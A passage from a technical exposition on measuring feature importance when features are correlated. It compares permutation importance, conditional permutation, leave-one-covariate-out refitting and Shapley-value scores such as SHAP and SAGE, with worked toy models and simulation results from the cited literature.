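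With independent features, all three methods ranked the features correctly. When X₁ and X₂ were correlated, the forest and the network ranked them above X₃, X₄ and X₅, although all five have the same coefficient. Both methods often ranked X₁ and X₂ above X₉ as well, whose coefficient is 20 percent larger. The linear model kept the correct order. The 2021 journal version, *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*, adds Siyu Zhou as a third author but keeps the simulation and its findings.

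Extrapolation in the corners is only part of the explanation. The correlation also nearly doubles the variance of X₁ + X₂, so the two features jointly account for more of the outcome. Hooker and Mentch argue that a forest therefore splits more often on at least one of them. Forests commonly flatten a feature's effect near the ends of its range, and the additional splits reduce this flattening. The effects of X₃, X₄ and X₅ are still flattened, so their scores are too low in comparison.

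A follow-up test varied the correlation from 0 to 0.9 and the sample size from 100 to 5,000 rows. Here X₁ and X₂ had coefficients of only 0.8, so they should have ranked below X₃, X₄ and X₅. In small samples, any correlation lifted them above those three, especially in the forests' out-of-bag scores. More data removed the error when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong. With strong correlation, the pair's average rank on a scale from 1 (least important) to 10 should have been 4 but never fell below 5.

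### Unstable scores from neural networks

Averages over many simulations do not show how much the scores vary between datasets, which matters more to an analyst who has only one dataset. Zhu and Apley measured this variation in a test with two features. They placed 200 rows along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and added slight noise to each feature, so that X₁ and X₂ typically differed by less than 0.1. The outcome was X₁ + X₂² plus noise. They generated 100 such datasets, trained a neural network on each, and compared ALE scores with permutation importance and SHAP. SHAP divides each prediction among the features. Like permutation importance, the version of SHAP in this test replaces feature values without regard to the other features.

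The table gives the square roots of the scores, with standard deviations across datasets in parentheses. The permutation scores are divided by √2 to put them on the same scale as the others.

| Score | X₁ | X₂ | Average gap between the two | Dataset with the largest gap (X₁, X₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | 0.293 | 0.304 | | |
| ALE, main effect | 0.288 (0.036) | 0.307 (0.031) | 0.051 | 0.202, 0.379 |
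| Permutation | 0.335 (0.092) | 0.363 (0.132) | 0.098 | 0.142, 0.658 |
| SHAP | 0.301 (0.067) | 0.328 (0.132) | 0.127 | 0.689, 0.005 |

All three methods are roughly right on average, though permutation importance is 14 to 19 percent too high. Relative to their means, however, the permutation and SHAP scores vary two to four times as much as the ALE scores. In the worst case for SHAP, X₂ appeared to have almost no influence, although the two features should score nearly the same. The networks' cross-validated R² was close to the best possible value of 0.972, so an analyst would not normally have noticed a problem with them.

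Zhu and Apley think extrapolation is the likely cause, and the small sample probably contributed. The ALE scores were also somewhat unstable, and in their worst case X₂ scored almost twice as high as X₁. When two features have nearly identical values, 200 noisy rows contain limited information about which one is responsible for the outcome, and avoiding extrapolation does not add to that information.

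### What random forest permutation importance converges to

More data would eventually correct these errors if training rows filled the empty corners. In *MDA for random forests*, Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021) derive the value that permutation importance (also called mean decrease accuracy, or MDA) approaches in this case. They assume that the features take values in a box, that every region of the box has some chance of containing a row, and that the forest approaches the true function f as the data grow. Under these assumptions, the forest becomes accurate even on shuffled rows, and the score converges to E[(f(X) − f(X′))²], where X′ is again the row X with Xⱼ replaced by an independent draw.

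With dependent features, this limit is no longer twice the total index. To see what it is, hold all the other features fixed. Then f(X) varies because Xⱼ varies among rows with those values, while f(X′) varies because the new draw comes from all rows. The two are independent of each other, and the mean squared difference between independent quantities is the sum of their variances plus the squared difference between their means. Averaging over the other features gives

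permutation importance = Tⱼ + Mⱼ + Dⱼ.

- Tⱼ is the total index, as before.
- Mⱼ = E[Var(f(X′) | all features but Xⱼ)] is what the total index would be if Xⱼ were independent of the other features.
- Dⱼ is the average squared difference between the two means, E[f(X) | all features but Xⱼ] and E[f(X′) | all features but Xⱼ].

In Model B, X₁ has a mean of 0.9·X₂ and a variance of 0.19 among rows with the same X₂, whereas a value of X₁ drawn independently of X₂ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

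| Feature | Tⱼ | Mⱼ | Dⱼ | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.19 | 1 | 0.81 | 2 |
| X₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X₃ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |

In every additive model, a stronger correlation lowers T₁ and raises D₁ by the same amount, so the correlation does not affect the total.

Software packages differ in which parts they estimate. scikit-learn's function and the tree-by-tree version in the R package ranger converge to the full sum. The R package randomForestSRC also has a version that averages the predictions of many trees, each with its own shuffle, before it computes the error. Averaging removes the variance from the random draws, so the limit is Tⱼ + Dⱼ, which is half the usual score when the model is additive. When the model has interactions and the features are dependent, the versions can rank features differently.

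Interactions also change the relative sizes of Tⱼ and Dⱼ. Bénard and colleagues illustrate this with five normal features of variance 1. The function is 1.5·X₁·X₂ when X₃ is positive and X₄·X₅ when it is negative. The correlation is 0.9 between X₁ and X₂ and 0.6 between X₄ and X₅. The next table gives the exact scores as fractions of the outcome's variance, and estimates from forests of 300 trees trained on 3,000 rows.

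| Feature | Total index | Half the permutation importance, exact | The same, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| X₃ | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| X₄ and X₅ | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.10 |

The total index measures how much explained variance a model loses without the feature. By that standard, X₁ is less important than X₄, because X₂ contains most of the information in X₁. But the exact permutation importance of X₁ is three times that of X₄, and about two thirds of it comes from D₁. In this example, D₁ is larger than the other two parts combined when the correlation is above 0.71. This distortion follows from the definition of permutation importance, so it would remain with unlimited data and a perfect model.

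Extrapolation error also lowers the estimated scores here. The exact score of X₁ is 0.64, but the forests' estimate is only 0.24, which moves X₁ from first place to below X₃. A likely reason is that the product X₁·X₂ is strongly negative only when the two features have large values of opposite sign, which almost never happens in the training data. Shuffling creates many such rows, but a tree can predict only averages of training outcomes, so its predictions change far less than the true function does.

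Finite-sample errors can be misleading even when the limit is correct. Bénard and colleagues simulated an additive model with 200 features in five groups of 40, with correlations of 0.8 within each group. One feature per group affected the outcome, with a coefficient of 2 for X₁ and 1 for the other four. The exact scores of the other 195 features are zero. With 1,000 rows, the tree-by-tree version of permutation importance never placed the five relevant features in the top five, and the version based on the whole forest did so a third of the time. In one ranking from the tree-by-tree version, the seven features just below X₁ were all irrelevant members of its group.

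In these examples, the forest can improve with more data, but in the pregnancy example, no amount of data will include pregnant men. The assumption that every region can contain a row is then false, and Bénard and colleagues note that the permutation score may not converge to its target.

### The case for marginal sampling

Permutation importance uses marginal sampling, drawing replacement values without regard to the other features. Its main advantage is that only features the model uses can get a nonzero score. If a model ignores X₂, shuffling X₂ changes no prediction, so the score is zero however strongly X₂ correlates with other features. Borgonovo and colleagues cite Verdinelli and Wasserman's proof of the converse for the average squared change in prediction, which is zero only if the model does not depend on the feature. Scores that account for dependence between features can lack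 this property, as the first-order index does.

Zhu and Apley defend the property by arguing that a score should describe a feature's direct effect on predictions. In a linear model, raising X₁ by one unit changes the prediction by X₁'s coefficient, whatever its correlation with X₂. They add that the correlation may not last. If a factory has always raised temperature and pressure together but later controls them separately, the engineers will need to know what each one does by itself.

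Bénard and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose of the ranking. An analyst who wants accurate predictions from few features should keep only one of two nearly identical features, and marginal scores can mislead the analyst by rating both highly. An expert who wants to know which quantities influence the outcome may need both features, since they can measure physically different quantities. Bénard and colleagues consider permutation importance well suited to this purpose when the true function is additive.

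However, the guarantee of a zero score applies to the fitted model, and a flexible model usually depends at least slightly on every feature. Model g depends on X₂ although Model B does not, so X₂'s score of 1.4 correctly describes how g behaves when X₁ and X₂ vary independently. If future rows resemble the training data, this behaviour hardly matters, and an analyst would be wrong to rank X₂ above X₃. But if the correlation might not hold in future data, the high score is a useful warning, because g would then make large errors that no test on the original data could have revealed.

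## Conditional permutation and refitting without a feature

Two main methods measure a feature's importance without evaluating the model on implausible rows. Conditional permutation importance replaces the feature's values only with values that are plausible given the rest of the row. Refitting deletes the feature and trains a new model without it. Under squared error, both estimate the total index, which shrinks when features are strongly correlated, even if their effects on the predictions stay the same.

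### Drawing plausible replacement values

Conditional permutation draws the new value of Xⱼ from its distribution among rows with the same values of all the other features. In Model B, where X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.9, X₁ has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.44 among rows with X₂ = 2. About 95 percent of the replacements for such a row lie between 0.9 and 2.7, whereas an ordinary shuffle could give it any value of X₁. The conditional distribution is unknown in real data, so the analyst has to approximate it.

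Strobl and colleagues proposed the first method in 2008, for random forests. According to Zhu and Apley, it finds the features highly correlated with Xⱼ, uses each tree's cut points on those features to divide the rows into groups, and shuffles Xⱼ only within each group.

The small tree described earlier, which splits on the irrelevant X₂ at 0.5 and on X₁ at 0.25 and 0.75, shows how much shuffling within groups helps. Suppose that X₁ and X₂ are equal in every row and spread evenly between 0 and 1. To score X₂, the method shuffles it separately among rows with X₁ below 0.25, between 0.25 and 0.75, and above 0.75. No prediction changes in the two outer groups, but in the middle group X₂ can still cross 0.5, which sends some rows to the wrong leaf. The grouped shuffle therefore raises the mean squared error by 0.016, compared with 0.078 for an ordinary shuffle and a correct score of zero.

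Narrower groups would remove more of the error, but each group needs enough rows to shuffle. Zhu and Apley point out that when Xⱼ is correlated with many features, the groups have to be wide, and some extrapolation remains.

Fisher and colleagues shuffle residuals instead. They predict Xⱼ from the other features with a regression, subtract the prediction from the actual value, shuffle these residuals among the rows, and add them back to the predictions. In Model B, a row with X₂ = 2 and X₁ = 2.1 has a predicted X₁ of 1.8 and a residual of 0.3. If the shuffle gives it another row's residual of −0.4, its new X₁ is 1.4.

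Shuffling residuals between rows works only if the residuals have the same distribution everywhere. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2025), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, note that this condition holds for independent features and for jointly normal features, but is restrictive otherwise. Borgonovo and colleagues illustrate the problem with two strongly correlated features that are uniform between 0 and 1. A row with a predicted value of 0.98 can receive a residual of 0.05, which gives it an impossible value of 1.03.

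Their remedy is to shuffle the residuals on a different scale:

1. Convert every feature to normal scores. A value at the 10th percentile of its feature, for example, becomes −1.28, the 10th percentile of the standard normal distribution.
2. Predict the normal score of Xⱼ from the normal scores of the other features with a flexible regression.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the rows and add them to the predictions.
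4. Convert each new score back to the value of Xⱼ at the same percentile.

Step 4 keeps every new value within the observed range. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the original ones if the features have a Gaussian copula, which means their normal scores are jointly normal. Each feature can then have a distribution of any shape, but a single correlation has to describe the dependence between any two features.

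The assumption fails, for example, if X₁ is standard normal and X₂ is its square. The average of X₁ is zero at every value of X₂, so the regression in step 2 predicts zero for every row. The residuals are then just the values of X₁, so the algorithm shuffles X₁ without restriction and could assign X₁ = 0 to a row with X₂ = 4.

Another option is to replace feature values with knockoffs, artificial copies of the features developed to limit false discoveries in feature selection. A knockoff of Xⱼ has the same relationship to the other features as Xⱼ does. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou used knockoffs this way, and Borgonovo and colleagues generated them from normal scores, under the same copula assumption as before. However, a knockoff can remain correlated with the value it replaces, even given the other features. The prediction then changes less than it would with an independent draw, and the score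 is too low.

### Results with the Gaussian-transformed methods

Borgonovo and colleagues tested both Gaussian-transformed methods on Hooker and Mentch's linear function of ten features, using 50 simulated datasets of 2,000 rows. When X₁ and X₂ are independent, the correct score for each is 0.167. When their correlation is 0.9, the correct conditional score for each is about 0.033, which is below the 0.042 for X₇, a feature with half their coefficient. Both methods gave scores close to the correct values for linear models and neural networks. The scores for random forests varied more, and the forests were less accurate, with a test R² of 0.85 compared with 0.99 for the other models.

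A linear regression with all pairwise interactions, fitted to the Boston house price data, had a test R² of 0.92. Ordinary permutation importance ranked the share of land zoned for large lots first, with a score of about 220, although the variance of the prices is only 84. The residual method reduced this score to 0.72 and ranked highway access and the property tax rate highest. The knockoff method reduced the zoning score only to 54.

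Correlated features score lower with conditional permutation than with ordinary shuffling even when the model is perfect, so a lower score does not prove that extrapolation had inflated the original one. In the neural network for the same data, highway access scored about four times as high with ordinary shuffling as with the residual method. In an additive model, a correlation of 0.87 with another feature would produce that ratio without any extrapolation error. The evidence of inflation is stronger for the regression, because its predictions on freely shuffled rows included a long tail of extreme prices that the residual method removed.

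### Refitting without the feature

Refitting needs no replacement values. Lei and colleagues studied the approach in 2018 under the name LOCO, for "leave one covariate out". An analyst trains a model on all features, trains another without Xⱼ, and compares their losses on new data:

LOCOⱼ = loss of the model without Xⱼ − loss of the full model.

For the bicycle data, this requires fitting eight additional models, one per feature. The score is the accuracy an analyst would lose by no longer collecting the feature.

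Hooker, Mentch and Zhou proposed two variants that keep the number of columns the same. In permute-and-relearn, they shuffle the column of Xⱼ and then fit a new model to the altered data. The shuffled column contains no information about the outcome, so with enough data the new model learns not to use it. In condition-and-relearn, they replace the column with values that are plausible given the other features, which add no information beyond those features. Both have the advantage that settings that depend on the number of columns, such as the number of candidate features at each split in a forest, do not change.

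Williamson and colleagues measure the importance of Xⱼ as R² with all features minus R² without Xⱼ. Under squared error, this equals LOCO divided by the variance of the outcome, so both measures rank features the same way.

### Why these scores share a target

In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) prove that refitting and conditional permutation both lead to the total index under squared error. The result applies to ideal models, which equal the conditional mean of the outcome. Let f(X) be the best prediction from all features and f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ) the best prediction without Xⱼ.

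For refitting, the error of the smaller model is

Y − f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ) = ε + [f(X) − f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ)],

where ε is the noise. By the same steps as for permutation importance, the rise in loss is E[(f(X) − f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ))²]. Since f₋ⱼ is the average of f among rows with the same values of the other features, this is the average variance of f within such rows. That is the definition of Tⱼ, and it holds whether or not the features are independent.

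An analyst can also obtain f₋ⱼ without refitting, by averaging the full model's predictions over the conditional distribution of Xⱼ given X₋ⱼ. This procedure, called conditional averaging, computes f₋ⱼ as E[f(X) | X₋ⱼ] and therefore has the same target as LOCO.

Conditional permutation uses only one plausible value. The original and new predictions are then two independent draws from the same distribution, so the loss rises by 2·Tⱼ, and half of conditional permutation importance is the total index. With an average over k plausible values, the rise is

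(1 + 1/k)·Tⱼ,

which is 2·Tⱼ for a single draw and approaches Tⱼ as k grows. Reyero Lobo and colleagues therefore multiply the rise by k/(k + 1), which gives the total index for any number of draws.

Model B, f = X₁ + 0·X₂ + 0.5·X₃, provides a check. Without X₁, the best prediction is 0.9·X₂ + 0.5·X₃, and the squared error rises by the variance of X₁ that X₂ does not explain, which is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Conditional averaging gives the same prediction and score. With conditional permutation, the old and new values of X₁ differ by 0.38 in mean square, and half of this is 0.19. Removing X₂ does not change the error, because f does not use it. Removing X₃ raises it by 0.25, so X₃ outranks X₁ although its coefficient is half as large.

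Conditional permutation also gives the right scores for the slightly wrong model g, for which ordinary permutation importance ranked the irrelevant X₂ above X₃. Plausible replacements keep the typical size of X₁ − X₂ the same, so the extra term in (X₁ − X₂)² contributes as much error after the replacement as before. The halved scores are exactly 0.19 for X₁, 0 for X₂ and 0.25 for X₃.

Du and colleagues independently prove that, under squared error, LOCO importance equals half of conditional permutation importance, and they warn that the two may differ under other losses.

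### Does refitting explain the model or the algorithm?

In his textbook, Christoph Molnar instead distinguishes the two procedures by the number of models involved. Conditional permutation examines one fitted model, whereas refitting involves several, so he argues that LOCO tells an analyst more about how the learning algorithm reacts to a missing feature. Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept that refitting makes scores depend on the training algorithm, but they argue that a model usually stands in for the process that generated the data, and that scores with the same population target are comparable however an analyst computes them.

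A model that is not ideal shows what is at stake. Suppose that the outcome follows Model B plus noise, and that a regression method with a penalty on large coefficients divides the effect of X₁ equally between the two correlated features:

h = 0.5·X₁ + 0.5·X₂ + 0.5·X₃.

This model explains 96 percent of the variance of f. Suppose also that the method finds the best possible prediction when either X₁ or X₂ is missing, and leaves the coefficients of X₁ and X₂ at 0.5 when X₃ is missing.

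| Score | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total index of Model B | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Half of conditional permutation importance of h | 0.095 | 0 | 0.25 |
| LOCO | 0.14 | −0.05 | 0.25 |

The conditional permutation score of X₁ is half the correct value because h uses only half of X₁'s effect. LOCO is negative for X₂ because the algorithm predicts better without it, which testing h alone could not reveal. Molnar's distinction therefore holds for actual fits. Reyero Lobo and colleagues are right about the target, since both rows would approach the first with more data and a weaker penalty.

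In experiments with gradient boosting on bicycle rental data, methods that target the total index gave similar values and rankings. The results of the refitting methods varied more between repetitions. Two models trained separately differ partly by chance, and this difference can be as large as the effect of a minor feature.

Computation can also decide between the procedures. Refitting repeats the most computationally demanding step, training the main model, for every feature. Conditional permutation trains that model once but needs a model of each feature given the others. Reyero Lobo and colleagues note that these feature models are often simpler, and an analyst can train them on rows without a recorded outcome. The choice also depends on the purpose. Conditional permutation suits a company that has to explain a model it already uses, because the procedure examines that model. If the company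 wants to know whether to keep paying for a measurement, refitting is more direct because it shows how well a model can predict without it.

### Unique information or deflated importance?

For a linear model, the total index is

Tⱼ = (coefficient of Xⱼ)² · (variance of Xⱼ that the other features leave unexplained).

For two standardised features with correlation ρ, the second factor is 1 − ρ². In Model B, X₃ scores higher than X₁ once the correlation between X₁ and X₂ exceeds 0.87, and X₁'s score approaches zero as the correlation approaches 1.

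ICE curves show why the total index for X₁ is lower when the features are correlated. In Model B, every ICE curve for X₁ is a straight line with a slope of 1, whatever the correlation. Each curve has a variance of 1 over all values of X₁. The total index counts only the part of each curve where X₁ is plausible given the row's other features, and the variance over that part is 0.19. ALE adds up short steps across the whole range of X₁, so its score for X₁ is still 1.

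The lower score can be interpreted as a correct measure of unique information. An analyst who can keep only two features of Model B should discard X₂. If the choice is instead between dropping X₁ and dropping X₃ from the original three, the analyst should know that X₂ can replace most of X₁ but none of X₃. Reyero Lobo and colleagues give the example of house prices, where the number of rooms and the floor area overlap. An analyst interested in unique contributions may want to discount both, while the neighbourhood adds information that neither contains.

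Zhu and Apley want a score to describe a feature's direct effect on predictions, so they consider the score of X₁ too low. They regard this underestimation as just as serious as extrapolation, whereas Hooker, Mentch and Zhou recommend conditional methods. Isabella Verdinelli and Larry Wasserman take a position in between in *Feature Importance: A Closer Look at Shapley Values and LOCO* (2023). They call LOCO's dependence on correlation technically correct, but expect users to misread a score near zero as proof that the outcome does not depend on the feature.

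Du and colleagues show how serious such a misreading could be. If two features are identical, both score zero, however large their coefficients are. In another example, X₁ is the square of X₂, and the outcome may depend on X₁ alone. X₁ scores zero because X₂ determines it exactly. X₂ also scores zero because, once X₁ is known, X₂ adds only its sign, which doesn't affect the outcome. An analyst who deleted both features would lose all of the model's predictive power.

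The disagreement is largely about what happens when a feature becomes unavailable. Suppose that X₁ in Model B comes from a sensor. If the sensor breaks and sends random readings, and nobody retrains the model, the squared error rises by 2, which is the ordinary permutation importance. If engineers remove the sensor and retrain the model, it relies on X₂ instead and the error rises by only 0.19. A low conditional score therefore justifies removing one feature while its substitutes remain. It does not show that the current model makes little use of the feature, or that several low-scoring features can be removed together.

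### Repairs and their costs

Several researchers have tried to give correlated features more credit. Their methods give very different results for Model B:

| Score | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Normalised LOCO | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Decorrelated LOCO, from the correct model | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Decorrelated LOCO, from the slightly wrong model g | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| LOCO after dropping correlated features | 1 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
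| Disentangled Feature Importance | 0.595 | 0.405 | 0.25 |

Normalised LOCO divides the ordinary LOCO score by the variance of Xⱼ that the other features leave unexplained. For X₁ this is 0.19/0.19 = 1. In any linear model the result is the squared coefficient, so scores are comparable only when the features are on a common scale. Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend this version as the simplest and most reliable. In nonlinear models, however, it usually reduces the influence of correlation without removing it.

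Its weakness is that it divides by a small number when features are highly correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, dividing by 0.19 multiplies any error in the LOCO estimate by about 5, and at 0.99 the factor is about 50. With identical features the score is zero divided by zero. Verdinelli and Wasserman also found that standard random forests gave estimates that were too low in a linear example with 21 equally correlated features, and that the bias grew with the correlation. They reduced the bias by fitting a linear regression first and training the forest on its residuals.

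In *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021) define decorrelated LOCO as the value LOCO would take if Xⱼ were independent of the other features and the function f stayed the same. This is the quantity Mⱼ from the earlier breakdown of permutation importance, and their later version divides it by the variance of Xⱼ. Mⱼ is guaranteed to equal half of ordinary permutation importance only for additive models, although Borgonovo and colleagues equate the two. In Bénard and colleagues' example with products of correlated features, X₁ has a decorrelated LOCO of 1.1, while half its permutation importance is 2.0.

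The correction brings back extrapolation. With model g in place of Model B, the irrelevant X₂ gets a score of 1.5, six times that of X₃. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this trade a "Faustian bargain". In one of their simulations, the outcome is 5·X₁ plus noise and another feature is 3·X₁² plus noise. The estimated decorrelated LOCO was much too low because the data contain almost no rows that could show a model what happens when one of these features varies without the other.

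Verdinelli and Wasserman also offer simpler substitutes. One assumes that Xⱼ has a linear effect and does not interact with other features, so the score needs only the coefficient and variance of Xⱼ. The model then extrapolates along a straight line, and the score's accuracy depends on how well the assumption holds. Another substitute drops every feature whose correlation with Xⱼ exceeds a threshold such as 0.5 and then computes LOCO. They describe this method as somewhat ad hoc. In Model B, for example, it drops X₁ before scoring X₂, so X₂ gets credit for the 81 percent of the variance of X₁ that it can predict.

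Disentangled Feature Importance avoids both refitting and models of each feature given the others. Du and colleagues proceed in three steps:

1. Transform the features into independent ones, called latent features, while moving the values as little as possible.
2. Compute the total index of each latent feature.
3. Give each original feature a share of every latent score, in proportion to the square of how strongly the original feature responds to that latent feature.

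In Model B, the transformation without smoothing gives X₁ = 0.847·Z₁ + 0.531·Z₂ and X₂ = 0.531·Z₁ + 0.847·Z₂, where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent with variance 1. The term X₁ in the model therefore gives Z₁ an index of 0.718 and Z₂ an index of 0.282. The share for X₁ is 0.718² + 0.282² = 0.595, and the share for X₂ is 2·0.718·0.282 = 0.405. With 0.25 for X₃, the scores sum to 1.25, the variance of f. For linear models with normal features, the method reproduces a division of R² that Genizi published in 1993.

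X₂ now outranks X₃, although f does not use X₂. Du and colleagues intend this result because they want to show which measurements carry the predictive signal. For example, if several genes reflect the activity of one biological pathway, each of them can receive credit. They state that a high score does not justify keeping a feature in a minimal set. Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that the method inflates the importance of irrelevant features and can produce many false discoveries.

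The scores also depend on the choice of latent features. If Z₁ were X₂ and Z₂ were the part of X₁ that X₂ does not explain, the latent features would still be independent, but X₁ would score 0.69 and X₂ would score 0.81, which reverses their order. Du and colleagues treat each transformation as defining a different target quantity, so an analyst has to report the transformation along with the scores.

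Correlated features can be scored as a group without extrapolation or a latent representation. In Model B, removing X₁ and X₂ together raises the squared error by 1, while removing X₃ raises it by 0.25. The group score shows that the pair matters most, which is not apparent from their separate scores of 0.19 and 0, but it does not show which of the two features is responsible.

To explore a single feature in this way, Verdinelli and Wasserman start with its own LOCO score, add the feature most correlated with it, recompute the score for the pair, and continue until the group contains every feature. For X₁ the scores are 0.19, 1 and 1.25, and for X₂ they are 0, 1 and 1.25. The large jump at the second step shows that the two features can largely replace each other. Unlike normalised group scores, these scores can only rise as the group grows, so the increases are easy to read.

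With many features, an analyst needs a systematic way to choose the groups. In *Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction*, Paillard, Collas and colleagues (2025) use a clustering algorithm that merges similar features step by step into a tree of increasingly large groups. They compute conditional permutation importance for every group in the tree. For p features there are 2p − 1 groups, including the single features, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to p.

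They applied the method to brain scans of healthy people and of patients with Alzheimer's disease or milder impairment, using grey matter density in 116 regions as features. The correlations between regions ranged from 0.32 to 0.94, so any single region is unlikely to add much information that the others don't provide. The method can still identify a group of neighbouring regions as important when it cannot single out one of them.

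Paillard and colleagues also pass importance down the tree. If two subgroups score much less separately than together, a rule divides the shortfall between them so that their scores add up to the score of the whole group. This restores importance to features that would otherwise score close to zero. The division is a convention, however, because the data contain little information about which of two nearly identical features deserves the credit. The results also depend on the clustering, and Paillard and colleagues acknowledge that there is no obvious best way to choose it.

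## Importance from Shapley values

Any division of credit between overlapping features rests on a convention. The best-known one comes from Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a rule for dividing a payoff among the players who earned it together in a cooperative game. Researchers have since applied the rule to features, with a prediction, a variance or a gain in accuracy as the payoff. The ranking of features can depend on both the payoff and the way of averaging. In Model A, three scores built on the same rule give three different rankings.

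### The rule and its axioms

Suppose that features join a team one at a time, and let v(u) be the payoff that a set u of features achieves by itself. A feature contributes the amount by which the payoff rises when it joins, which depends on the features already present. Its Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders. For d features this is

φⱼ = Σ [ |u|! · (d − |u| − 1)! / d! ] · [v(u and j) − v(u)],

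where the sum runs over every set u without feature j, and |u| is the number of features in u. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in u come before j.

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The values add up to the payoff of all features minus the payoff of none.
- **Symmetry.** Two features that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
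- **Dummy.** A feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- **Additivity.** If a payoff is the sum of two others, each feature's value is the sum of its values for those two.

Additivity is the hardest axiom to defend as fair. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, cite game theorists who call it "mathematically convenient". Without it, other rules would satisfy the remaining axioms, such as an equal split among all features that are not dummies.

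### Three payoffs

| Score | Payoff of a set of features | Total to divide |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Expected prediction for one row, given these features | Prediction minus average prediction |
| Shapley effects | Variance of the expected prediction, given these features | Variance of the model's output |
| SAGE | Reduction in loss from knowing these features | Reduction in loss from knowing all features |

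Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017 to explain individual predictions. The model needs a value for every feature, so when only some features are known, SHAP averages the prediction over the others. Marginal sampling takes the other features' values from randomly chosen rows, and conditional sampling takes them from their distribution given the known features. The six-row example with f = X₁·X₂ shows the calculation for marginal sampling. Row 6 has X₁ = 6, X₂ = 4 and a prediction of 24.

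| Known features | Expected prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 9.33 |
| X₁ = 6 | 12 |
| X₂ = 4 | 14 |
| Both | 24 |

X₁ adds 2.67 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 6.33. X₂ adds 4.67 or 12, which average 8.33. Together the two values account for the difference of 14.67 between this prediction and the average prediction.

The expected prediction of 12 is also the height of the PD curve for X₁ at X₁ = 6. With marginal sampling, every payoff is a PD function of one or more features. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) defines SHAP with these payoffs.

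Conditional sampling is harder to carry out. Row 6 is the only row with X₁ = 6 and the only row with X₂ = 4, so the expected prediction given either value is 24, and each feature gets a Shapley value of 7.33. In most real data, too, few rows match exactly, so an analyst has to model how the features depend on each other.

A global score combines the SHAP values of many rows. A plain average does not work because positive and negative values cancel. Zhu and Apley point out that the average SHAP values of all features sum to zero. Analysts therefore average the absolute values or the squares. *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses the variance and warns against inferring much from a single row. In the model cos(2πX₁) + sin(2πX₂), for example, the SHAP value of X₁ is zero wherever the cosine crosses zero, although the model uses X₁.

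In 2014, Art Owen proposed using the variance of the output as the payoff when features are independent. Song and colleagues extended this to dependent features in 2016 under the name Shapley effects. Statisticians had long divided the R² of a linear regression in the same way, by averaging each feature's contribution to R² over all orders of entry. The first-order index measures a feature's contribution when it enters first, the total index measures it when the feature enters last, and the Shapley effect averages it over all orders.

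**Predictive performance.** Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, proposed SAGE (Shapley additive global importance). They measure how much the loss falls from that of a constant prediction as the features become known. Under squared error, if the model equals the conditional mean of the outcome, this reduction equals the variance that the known features explain. SAGE with conditional sampling then gives the Shapley effects.

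The two differ when the model is wrong. In the earlier example of a model with a useless term 0.5·X₂, the permutation importance of X₂ is zero, but its SAGE value is −0.25. The SAGE value is negative because averaging over X₂ removes the term and makes the predictions more accurate. For any additive model with independent features, the SAGE value under squared error is the permutation importance minus the PD variance.

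Covert and colleagues used this sensitivity to error to find corrupted data. They trained a model on records from a bank's marketing campaign, then shifted the month by one in a test set. The month's SAGE value fell well below its value on intact data. A SHAP score of the model's output could not reveal the mistake as directly, because it is computed without the outcome.

### Estimation and cost

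The eight bicycle features form 256 sets, and each additional feature doubles that number. If an analyst estimates each payoff from 100 sampled rows, computing exact SHAP values for all 728 days takes more than 18 million predictions, compared with 5,824 for shuffling every column once. In *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022) trace most difficulties in approximating SHAP to the choices of how many sets to evaluate and which distribution supplies the missing values.

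Shapley values are also the coefficients of a weighted regression in which each observation is a set of features and the outcome is the set's payoff. KernelSHAP, which works with any model, fits this regression to only a sample of the sets. The smallest and largest sets get the most weight. With eight features, a set of one or seven gets 20 times the weight of a set of four. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but KernelSHAP draws values for the missing features from their marginal distribution, so it estimates a different quantity when features are dependent.

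TreeSHAP computes Shapley values faster for forests and boosted trees. Its original version estimated conditional averages from the share of training rows in each leaf. Kumar and colleagues note that it still could not assign importance to a feature absent from the trees, because the trees contain no information about it.

For linear models, marginal SHAP values need no sampling. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show that each value is the feature's coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its mean. They also derive conditional SHAP values for linear models with normally distributed features. That calculation still grows exponentially with the number of features, but an analyst needs to do it only once per model, after which each row takes a few matrix multiplications.

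SAGE can skip the explanations of single predictions. Covert and colleagues prove that a SAGE value is the average, over all rows, of the Shapley values for each row's loss. Estimating those values accurately for every row would waste effort, since only their average matters. Their algorithm instead works as follows:

1. Pick a random row and a random order of the features.
2. Start with the loss of the average prediction.
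3. Reveal the row's features one at a time. After each, average the prediction over random values of the features still hidden, and compute the loss.
4. Credit each drop in loss to the feature just revealed.
5. Repeat with new rows and orders, and average the credits.

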